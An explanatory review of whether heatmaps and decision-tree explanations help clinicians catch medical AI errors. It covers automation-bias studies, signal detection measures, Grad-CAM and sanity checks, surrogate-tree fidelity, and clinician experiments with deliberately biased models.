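# Do saliency maps or decision-tree explanations help human reviewers catch an AI model's errors?

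## What it means to catch a model's error, and how it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Its uses include diagnosing breast cancer or melanoma, setting drug doses and predicting the response to chemotherapy (Hildt, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Many of these programs now use machine learning models too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. The models make mistakes, and a clinician normally has the final decision. Developers often attach an explanation to the advice, such as a coloured overlay on a scan or the rule that produced the answer. The reasoning is that someone who sees why a model gave its answer should notice when the answer is wrong.

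Five radiology societies warn in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on whether human readers catch an AI tool's errors. One example they cite is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grading of breast findings that guides the next step in care. Each image was shown with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

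| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct category, suggestion right | Correct category, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to favour automated advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The group sizes come from a press release by the publisher, RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the years of experience from a trade report by AuntMinnie, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

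The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than clinical systems make, and that the readings did not affect any patient's care. The radiologists also had a suggestion beside every image, so the table compares right advice with wrong advice and does not show how many of the 12 cases they would have misjudged unaided. According to RSNA, the interface displayed its result as a heatmap that the reader could turn off. Accuracy fell sharply even with a heatmap available, but there was no group without one, so the experiment cannot show whether the heatmap reduced the drop or increased it.

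### Heatmaps, rules and trees

A heatmap, or saliency map, is an overlay marking the parts of an image that a method scores as important to the model's output. If a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, the heatmap might color the base of the left lung red and everything else blue. The reviewer can then check whether anything in the red patch looks like pneumonia.

Rules and trees suit data that come as numbers and categories. The two examples here are invented, and much too crude for a ward. A rule list runs from the top and stops at the first rule that fits:

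- If the patient is over 75 and confused, the risk is high.
- Otherwise, if the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute, the risk is high.
- Otherwise, the risk is low.

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of splits. For example, a tree might first split on blood pressure and rate the risk as high if the pressure is below 90. Otherwise, it splits on temperature and rates the risk as low if the patient has no fever. If the patient has a fever, the risk depends on the white cell count. For a feverish patient with normal blood pressure and a normal count, the tree outputs "low risk", and the path through the three splits is the rationale, meaning the reasons given for that output. A rationale can also be written as rules or ordinary text.

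A model is intrinsically interpretable when people can read the calculation that produces its advice, as they can with a short list of rules or a small tree. Hildt puts decision trees and rule-based learners in this class. A separate method computes a post-hoc explanation for a model that already exists, usually a black box whose workings people cannot read. Heatmaps over medical images are generally post hoc. Hildt describes a project on Alzheimer's disease in which researchers applied one explanation method to three neural networks, all of which classified brain scans with better than 82% accuracy. The highlighted brain regions overlapped only in part. The networks may have relied on different regions, or the method may have approximated some of the networks badly. A clinician cannot tell from the coloured scans which of these happened.

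Decision trees can also be post-hoc explanations. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict sepsis. An engineer runs 10,000 old patient records through the network and fits a small tree to its answers. The result is a surrogate tree, which is a tree fitted to imitate a black box. Suppose it agrees with the network on 9,000 of the records. On the other 1,000, its path leads to a conclusion the network did not reach, and even on the 9,000, the network may have reached the same answer by another route. The surrogate looks just like an interpretable model, but the advice still comes from the network, so a doctor who checks the tree's path has not checked how the network reached its answer. For that reason, surrogate trees belong with heatmaps among the post-hoc explanations.

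The example also shows how an explanation can go wrong in two largely independent ways. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Explanation correctness is how accurately it describes the case, whatever the model computed. For example, a model might call a mole malignant because a ruler lies next to it in the photograph. If the mole does have an irregular border, the explanation "irregular border" is correct but unfaithful, and nobody could tell from it that the model depends on rulers. A sepsis tree might instead receive a mistyped temperature of 39.5 for a patient without a fever. Its path, "fever, therefore high risk", is faithful to the calculation but false of the patient, and a nurse with a thermometer could catch the error from it.

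### Wrong outputs and faulty models

Catching an error can mean rejecting a single wrong output, as when a clinician decides not to follow the model's advice for one patient. It can also mean discovering that the model is faulty in general, which requires seeing a pattern across many patients. A reviewer who does one of these well will not necessarily do the other well.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that in a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors must have correctly dismissed many of those alerts, but they saw them one patient at a time, and nobody can see a model's overall record that way.

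The reverse case involves a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sound reason for the answer, like the ruler beside the mole. If the heatmaps repeatedly highlight the ruler, an attentive reviewer may conclude that the model is unsound even though every diagnosis so far has been right. An explanation could be useful this way without helping anyone reject a single wrong output. Both jobs also fall to overseers, who check the outputs, actions or internal workings of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems).

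Terms from medical testing can be ambiguous here because both the model and the reviewer can raise a false alarm. A model's false positive is an output that reports a condition that is absent, and its false negative is a failure to report one that is present. A reviewer raises a false alarm by rejecting a correct output. For example, if a model correctly marks an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) and the radiologist deletes the mark, the radiologist has raised a false alarm about the model, and the patient leaves with an undetected aneurysm.

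False positives and false negatives may mislead reviewers in different ways. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI reported an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Unlike the mammography experiment, this comparison has an unaided baseline, so the drop among inexperienced readers is easier to attribute to the AI's advice, though it rests on few readings. With a false negative, the reviewer has no finding to reject and usually no highlighted region to inspect. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers faced cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity,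 the share of these cancers they found, was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Underreliance can also lead to deaths. Researchers in Copenhagen built a program that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. By Hildt's account it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, yet in a randomised trial dispatchers with the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them. They seem to have disregarded the alerts. This may have been partly because the program gave no reasons, but nobody studied the cause. An explanation that made people more willing to accept advice would have been useful to the dispatchers, but harmful in the mammography experiment.

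### Why accuracy is not enough

The natural measure of how well a reviewer catches a model's errors is the error-detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. Studies often report the share of all final decisions that were correct instead, and one measure can rise while the other falls. In a hypothetical example, a model advises on 100 cases and is right on 80. A reviewer accepts or rejects each piece of advice, first without explanations and then, on comparable cases, with them.

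| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 83 |
| Error-detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2.5% |

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and adding explanations raises a reviewer's accuracy by one point but halves the number of errors the reviewer catches. A paper could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions. Accuracy rises because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so a small increase in the share of right outputs accepted outweighs a large drop in the share of wrong outputs rejected. A reviewer who accepted every output without reading it would score 80%.

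Researchers can use signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, to test whether explanations impaired a reviewer's ability to tell good advice from bad. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. The distributions of suspicion for right and wrong outputs overlap, and the reviewer rejects any output that arouses suspicion above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for human oversight of AI, with sensitivity as the ability to detect errors and response bias as the readiness to report them.

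Both quantities follow from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs rejected, which is the error-detection rate, and F is the reviewer's false-alarm rate. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.1 is −1.28), and assuming that both distributions are normal and equally wide:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

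Without explanations, d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. With them, d′ = z(0.25) − z(0.025) = −0.67 + 1.96 = 1.29. The reviewer is almost exactly as good as before at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the criterion rose from 0.64 to 1.32, so the reviewer now has to be much more suspicious of an answer before rejecting it. The explanations made the reviewer more willing to accept answers, and an instruction to trust the model more would have had the same result.

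Whether such a shift is bad depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. The reviewer now rejects six fewer right outputs and accepts five more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output does more than 1.2 times the damage of rejecting a right one, the explanations are harmful on balance. Because the model is usually right, a reviewer with this d′ would make the most correct decisions by catching only about a third of the errors.

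Real data can look like the invented table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 lay people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict decided correctly in 61.8% of trials. Those who also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the specifications, with written explanations, reached 66.9%. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time. The second group followed right advice more often than the first (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plain verdict and 0.38 for the full display, both very low.

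The mammography figures give a rougher estimate of d′. Inexperienced radiologists departed from 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones. They rejected at least 19.8% of the wrong suggestions, and possibly more, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader could reject a wrong suggestion but pick another wrong category. If they rejected only 19.8%, their d′ is about zero, meaning they overruled the supposed AI about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. For the very experienced readers, d′ is at least about 0.8.

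An error-detection rate on its own can also mislead. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate in sustained-attention research may mean that observers see less well or only that they have become more reluctant to respond. Conversely, a reviewer who rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than human reviewers, audit restaurant recommendations with planted errors. The models caught over 99% of the errors, but one went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the account of the checks supposedly behind each recommendation grew more detailed.

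It is also hard to tell how much reviewers rely on the model, because a radiologist who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have deferred to it or made the same mistake independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes this problem for measures of reliance in general. The usual remedy is to record the reviewer's own answer first, then show the advice and allow a revision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this logic to ten datasets, four of them medical. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These people, who had already committed to an answer, deferred to the AI far less readily than the radiologists who saw the suggestion alongside the image. The order of the steps may explain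 part of that difference, although the tasks differed too. Berger and colleagues also examined 16 versions with explanations, drawn from four of the datasets, and found no clear pattern in how the explanations changed sensitivity or the criterion.

Much of the research is poorly suited to showing whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants. Even a study that reports how often reviewers reject wrong outputs has fewer cases for estimating that rate than for estimating how often they accept right ones. In the invented example, 5 rejections out of 20 wrong outputs are compatible with a true error-detection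 rate from about 11% to 47%. The used-car experiment had three right outputs for every wrong one, and across its four displays the change in following right advice was statistically significant while the change in rejecting wrong advice was not. Experiments built this way will tend to detect when an explanation leads reviewers to follow more right advice but miss when it leads them to catch fewer errors, so "no significant change" in caught errors is weak evidence that reviewers caught as many as before.

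## What heatmaps and trees reveal about a model: tests without human reviewers

An explanation can expose a model's bad reason only if it depends on what the model computed. Researchers can test this without reviewers. For example, they can randomize the model's weights and see whether its heatmaps change, or count how often a surrogate tree gives the same answer as the model. These tests can show that some explanations have no chance of exposing a faulty model, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors.

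### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

One of the most widely used heatmap methods is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers that respond to visual patterns. The last layer of this kind outputs coarse grids called feature maps, one for each pattern. Each number in a grid measures how strongly its pattern appears in one part of the image. The rest of the network turns the grids into a score for each possible answer, such as "pneumonia".

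Grad-CAM first works out how much the pneumonia score would change if each number in each grid were slightly larger. The average of these changes (the gradients) over a grid is the weight of that pattern. The method then multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k in cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells in a grid, αₖ is the weight of pattern k, and L is the heatmap.

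Suppose a network detects two patterns, cloudy tissue and clear lung, on a grid of four cells. The gradients for pneumonia are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 for cloudy tissue, so its weight is their average, 0.5. For clear lung they are −0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and 0, so its weight is −0.2.

| Cell | Cloudy tissue | Clear lung | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
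| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software stretches this grid over the X-ray and colours it, with red for the highest value. Both cells on the right turn blue, although the clear lung at the top right counted against pneumonia and the bottom right had no effect. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether the healthy tissue affected the model's prediction.

The sum also doesn't show which pattern made the cell red. If the top left cell had contained a chest tube instead, with a strength of 2 and a weight of 1, it would have been exactly as red. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, treats this as a general limit of saliency maps, which can show where in the image the evidence was but not how the model interpreted it.

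Selvaraju and colleagues found the same limit with a photograph of a cat. Grad-CAM located the cat, but the heatmap was too coarse to show why the network had called it a tiger cat. In two of the networks they discuss, the heatmap was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell would be about 140 pixels across. To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces the network's score back to individual pixels and discards negative signals. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes and pointed ears, and looked like a much better explanation.

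### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. They made a new heatmap after each step. If the heatmap still looked the same once all the weights were random, it could not have depended on anything the network had learned.

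In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network did no better than chance. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. As a medical analogy, they describe CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same for the random diagnoses as for the true ones, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

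Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their pictures barely changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. The crisp outlines came mostly from the photograph, and an edge detector, which uses no model, produced strikingly similar pictures. A network with random weights would have given nearly the same outline of a cat, yet someone who sees that outline next to the answer "cat" may well find it convincing.

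Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, were harder to judge. Integrated Gradients multiplies a kind of averaged gradient by the pixel values, so a person looking at the maps would still have seen the bird from one test photograph after several rounds of scrambling. Yet when the researchers took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

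Grad-CAM passes these tests because its heatmaps change when the model's weights change, but they could still misrepresent what the weights do. Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures change. On structural similarity, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

The result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a test on images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight,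 so part of the original failure may be due to the photographs.

Researchers still use the 2018 procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier that uses the newer transformer design, and reports that the heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were random. But researchers still generally do not know what the correct heatmap for a given image would be, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out.

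### Does the heatmap land on the disease?

Radiologists' outlines of disease can substitute for the answer key. In a 2022 study, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta tried this on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Three others independently marked the same X-rays to provide a human score for comparison. The team then tested seven heatmap methods against the outlines.

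All seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its hottest point landed inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose, and it did especially badly on small or irregular findings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents this as evidence that heatmaps need more work before clinicians rely on them. The comparison somewhat favoured the radiologists, because the team had told them which findings each X-ray contained.

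Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) used the same outlines to test MedicalPatchNet, a model that needs no separate heatmap method. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately and averages the 64 scores. A map of those scores therefore shows exactly what the model averaged, including the evidence against a finding, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. MedicalPatchNet was almost as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type, with an AUROC (the chance that a model scores a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it) of 0.907 against 0.908 on the ten findings.

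The table gives the hit rate, the share of X-rays on which the hottest point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM explained the ordinary network.

| Finding | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 37.6% | 48.5% | 81.4% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 19.5% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Tubes and other devices | 27.2% | 66.8% | 93.3% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 51.6% | 48.2% | 51.0% |
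| Enlarged heart | 37.6% | 26.9% | 97.2% |

When a Grad-CAM heatmap misses the disease, either the model or the heatmap may be at fault, the same ambiguity that Hildt described in the Alzheimer's project. MedicalPatchNet largely removes this ambiguity because its map shows, apart from some smoothing, the values the model used to make its prediction. On about half of the X-rays, then, the model's strongest evidence did lie outside the outlined disease. Wienholt and colleagues note that this is not always a defect, since radiologists tend to mark the whole of an enlarged heart, while the edge alone may be enough for a model to detect the condition.

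A high hit rate does not prove that a heatmap is faithful, either. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R and every X-ray without one carries the letter L. A network trained on it relies entirely on the letters. A heatmap method that always highlights the letter is perfectly faithful but never scores a hit, so it ranks below a method that highlights bones at random and occasionally scores one.

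The benchmark has a more basic gap for a reviewer trying to catch errors. If a model reports a disease that is not there, there is no outline, so the heatmap has no correct location. The 2022 team's main scores covered only X-rays on which the finding was present. Wienholt and colleagues also scored the errors. They measured overlap, which is the area that the highlight and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. Where both a highlight and an outline existed, a variant of Grad-CAM called Grad-CAM++ led the better version of MedicalPatchNet by 0.238 to 0.168. With the errors included, MedicalPatchNet led by 0.069 to 0.054. But a highlight without an outline automatically scores zero, as does an outline without a highlight. The second comparison therefore depends heavily on how often each method highlights something when it should not, or fails to when it should. Neither comparison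 measures whether a misplaced highlight would make a reader suspicious.

*Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* uses a looser target, measuring how far heatmaps overlap with the lungs as a whole. It separately checks by eye, on selected cases, whether the heatmaps match the disease. The lung score can flag a model that relies on the image border, but a model that responds to the wrong thing inside the lungs would still score well.

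### How a decision tree grows

An algorithm grows a decision tree from past cases, one question at a time. Suppose ten people came to an emergency department with COVID-19 and the doctors admitted four of them. The algorithm tries yes-or-no questions about the patients and keeps the one that best separates those admitted from those sent home. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of the two outcomes. It is 0 if everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 for an even mix. For the ten patients, it is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48 before the first split.

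| Question | Admitted among "yes" | Admitted among "no" | Average impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein above 50? | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.16 |
| Older than 70? | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.40 |

C-reactive protein, or CRP, is a blood marker of inflammation. The CRP question leaves the groups less mixed, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree. The doctors sent everyone in the "no" group home, so that branch ends with the answer "home". The algorithm splits the "yes" group with another question, perhaps about breathing difficulty, and continues until each group contains only one answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

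If the hospital takes its advice from this tree, a patient's path through it doesn't need to be tested for faithfulness, but a path through a surrogate tree does.

AraucanaXAI, which Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues described in *Why did AI get this one wrong?* (2023), grows a new surrogate tree for every patient. A black box may be too complicated for one small tree to imitate across all patients, but simple enough to imitate among patients who resemble each other. The worked example in Ecosyste.ms' listing of the software, *araucana-xai*, uses breast cancer data. The program finds the 150 training cases most similar to the patient and adds 100 artificial ones, made by blending real cases. The black box then classifies all these cases, and the program grows a tree, at most three questions deep, that reproduces those classifications. The true diagnoses are not used at this stage. The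 patient's path through the tree becomes the explanation, which the doctor can read as a set of if-then rules.

The usual test of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, measured it on 50 COVID-19 patients for whom a black box had predicted either hospital or home care. AraucanaXAI's trees agreed with the black box in 48 cases, or 96%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 87% to 99%. SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature, agreed in all 50, but this is nearly automatic because its contributions add up to the black box's output by design.

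Bergomi and colleagues had picked the patients for an experiment on clinicians' reactions, and the black box's prediction was wrong in 25 of the 50 cases. The trees disagreed with the black box in only two cases. In those two, the path led to the opposite of the advice it was supposed to explain. The trees must therefore have repeated the black box's answer in at least 23 of the 25 wrong predictions. At 96% fidelity, when a prediction is wrong, the tree will nearly always give a path that leads to the same wrong answer.

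### The same answer for a different reason

Fidelity in this sense compares only outputs, so even a perfect score does not prove faithfulness. In the invented data below, the black box recommends hospital whenever CRP is above 50 and does not use the white cell count. Among patients A to D, high CRP and a high white cell count go together, so a question about either one separates the two groups perfectly. The algorithm needs only one of these questions, and it happens to use "white cells above 10".

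| Patient | CRP | White cells | Black box | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 13 | Hospital | Hospital |
| B | 65 | 12 | Hospital | Hospital |
| C | 20 | 7 | Home | Home |
| D | 10 | 8 | Home | Home |
| E | 80 | 8 | Hospital | Home |

The tree's fidelity is 100% on the first four patients. Only patient E, whose two values do not go together, shows that the tree is wrong about the reason for the model's predictions.

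The mistake could mislead a careful doctor. Suppose patient A's true CRP is 8 and someone typed 80. The black box recommends hospital because of the typing error, but the explanation reads "white cells above 10, therefore hospital". The doctor checks the white cell count against the laboratory report, finds it correct and accepts the advice. A faithful explanation would have cited the incorrect CRP value.

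More artificial patients like E would help the algorithm choose the right question. Blending real cases usually doesn't produce them, because two values that rise together in real patients usually rise together in the blends too. AraucanaXAI can also generate cases at random, which breaks such links, but many of those patients could not exist. The black box's answers for them may be a poor guide to its answers for real patients.

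### What a faithful explanation leaves to the reader

An explanation must be faithful to expose a model's reasoning, and the tests above can rule out unfaithful methods. A reviewer may sometimes catch an error without a faithful explanation, for instance when an unfaithful heatmap happens to draw attention to a patch of healthy lung, but this would be luck, and the reviewer would learn nothing reliable about the model.

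These tests don't show whether a reader will notice an error. Buonocore, Nicora and colleagues (2022) compared AraucanaXAI with two rival methods on predictions of death among patients with ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. They used four measures: fidelity, computing time, whether identical cases get identical explanations, and whether different cases get different ones. A method could do well on all four without helping anyone reject a wrong prediction. Müller found that automated heatmap scores typically diverge from the results of studies in which people work with the heatmaps, whether the scores measure faithfulness to the model or resemblance to the regions people would pick.

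One reason may be that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can look like a faithful explanation of a right one. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations in clinical software, notes that the features that contribute most to correct predictions may also contribute most to incorrect ones. If a sepsis model relies on fever and flags both a patient with sepsis and a patient with flu, a faithful explanation will show fever as the reason in both cases. The doctor can't tell from the explanations which patient has sepsis.

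An explanation that reveals a model's error helps only if the reader understands it. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray on which the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax. MedicalPatchNet's map and the heatmaps from three other methods all highlighted a chest tube. Doctors use such tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the tube predicts the label in the training data even when the lung has already re-expanded. A radiologist who recognizes this shortcut will reject the answer. Another might reason that a patient with a chest tube probably has a pneumothorax, and trust the wrong answer more because of the heatmap.

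## Experiments with clinicians: heatmaps beside wrong advice

To test whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a model's errors, an experiment needs an advice-only arm, in which clinicians see the same answers from the model without a heatmap. If the experiment compares heatmaps only with unaided work, any gain may come entirely from the advice. The experiment also needs enough wrong answers to measure how often clinicians reject them. Few experiments on medical images have met both requirements.

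### Models trained to be biased

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the larger experiments in *JAMA* in 2023. They tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

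Two of the nine vignettes came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six came with a model's ratings of the three diseases. In three of these, the ratings came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model the team had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone, so this experiment did have an advice-only arm.

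The table shows how far accuracy moved from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have had no effect, reduced accuracy slightly, or prevented more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the biased models. They did not prevent all of it, since clinicians with heatmaps were still at least 4.9 points below their unaided accuracy.

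The heatmaps gave clinicians a real chance to catch the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to reach a better diagnosis, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay on bone, know that thin bones are common in old age, and infer that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of infection. They then had to set the model's rating aside and diagnose the patient from everything else. Jabbour blames the difficulty of interpreting the heatmaps, and her explanation fits the chest-tube example, in which a faithful map helps only a reader who recognises the shortcut.

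The result is weaker evidence about the error-detection rate than it seems. The Hospitalist defines accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. A model that rates every 85-year-old as likely to have pneumonia will be right about those who do have it, so clinicians who agreed with a biased model were not always wrong. The measure also combines false positives with false negatives. Each clinician saw only three vignettes from biased models, which gave them little opportunity to notice a pattern across patients.

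Accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heatmaps for the standard models. If the heatmaps had simply made clinicians more willing to agree with the model, accuracy should have risen for the standard models and fallen further for the biased ones. It was higher for both, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

### A heatmap after the prediction, or before it

The Michigan team compared separate groups of clinicians. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues instead revealed the advice to each clinician in stages and recorded their answer at each stage. The participants were 35 neurosurgeons, including 21 residents. The neurosurgeons looked at brain scans from 25 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade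 glioma.

For each scan, the surgeons first gave their own answer. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer, and finally saw a heatmap and could change it again. The middle step serves as the advice-only condition. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. Jin and colleagues chose it from 16 methods because it scored best on tests of faithfulness to their model.

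The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The counts in the last two rows come from the team's record of how decisions changed.

| | Surgeon alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct when the model was right (of 670) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Correct when the model was wrong (of 89) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

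There were only two possible answers, so a surgeon who graded the tumour correctly despite a wrong prediction must have rejected it. The surgeons therefore caught 47% of the model's errors with the prediction alone and 48% with the heatmap. Seeing the prediction had reduced their correct answers on these scans by eight. The heatmap led them to correct three decisions but abandon two correct ones, a net gain of one. Their d′, which measures how well they told right predictions from wrong ones, rose from about 1.29 to 1.36.

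All 89 decisions concern the same three scans, so other scans might have given a different result. The heatmap may also have had less effect because the surgeons saw it only after answering twice. When Jin and colleagues asked whether they wanted to check the explanation, 23 of the 35 surgeons said yes on fewer than 30% of scans. The surgeons were more likely to want it when the prediction contradicted their own first answer. Checking mainly in those cases is a sensible way to save time, but it means that a surgeon who has made the same mistake as the model has little reason to look at the explanation.

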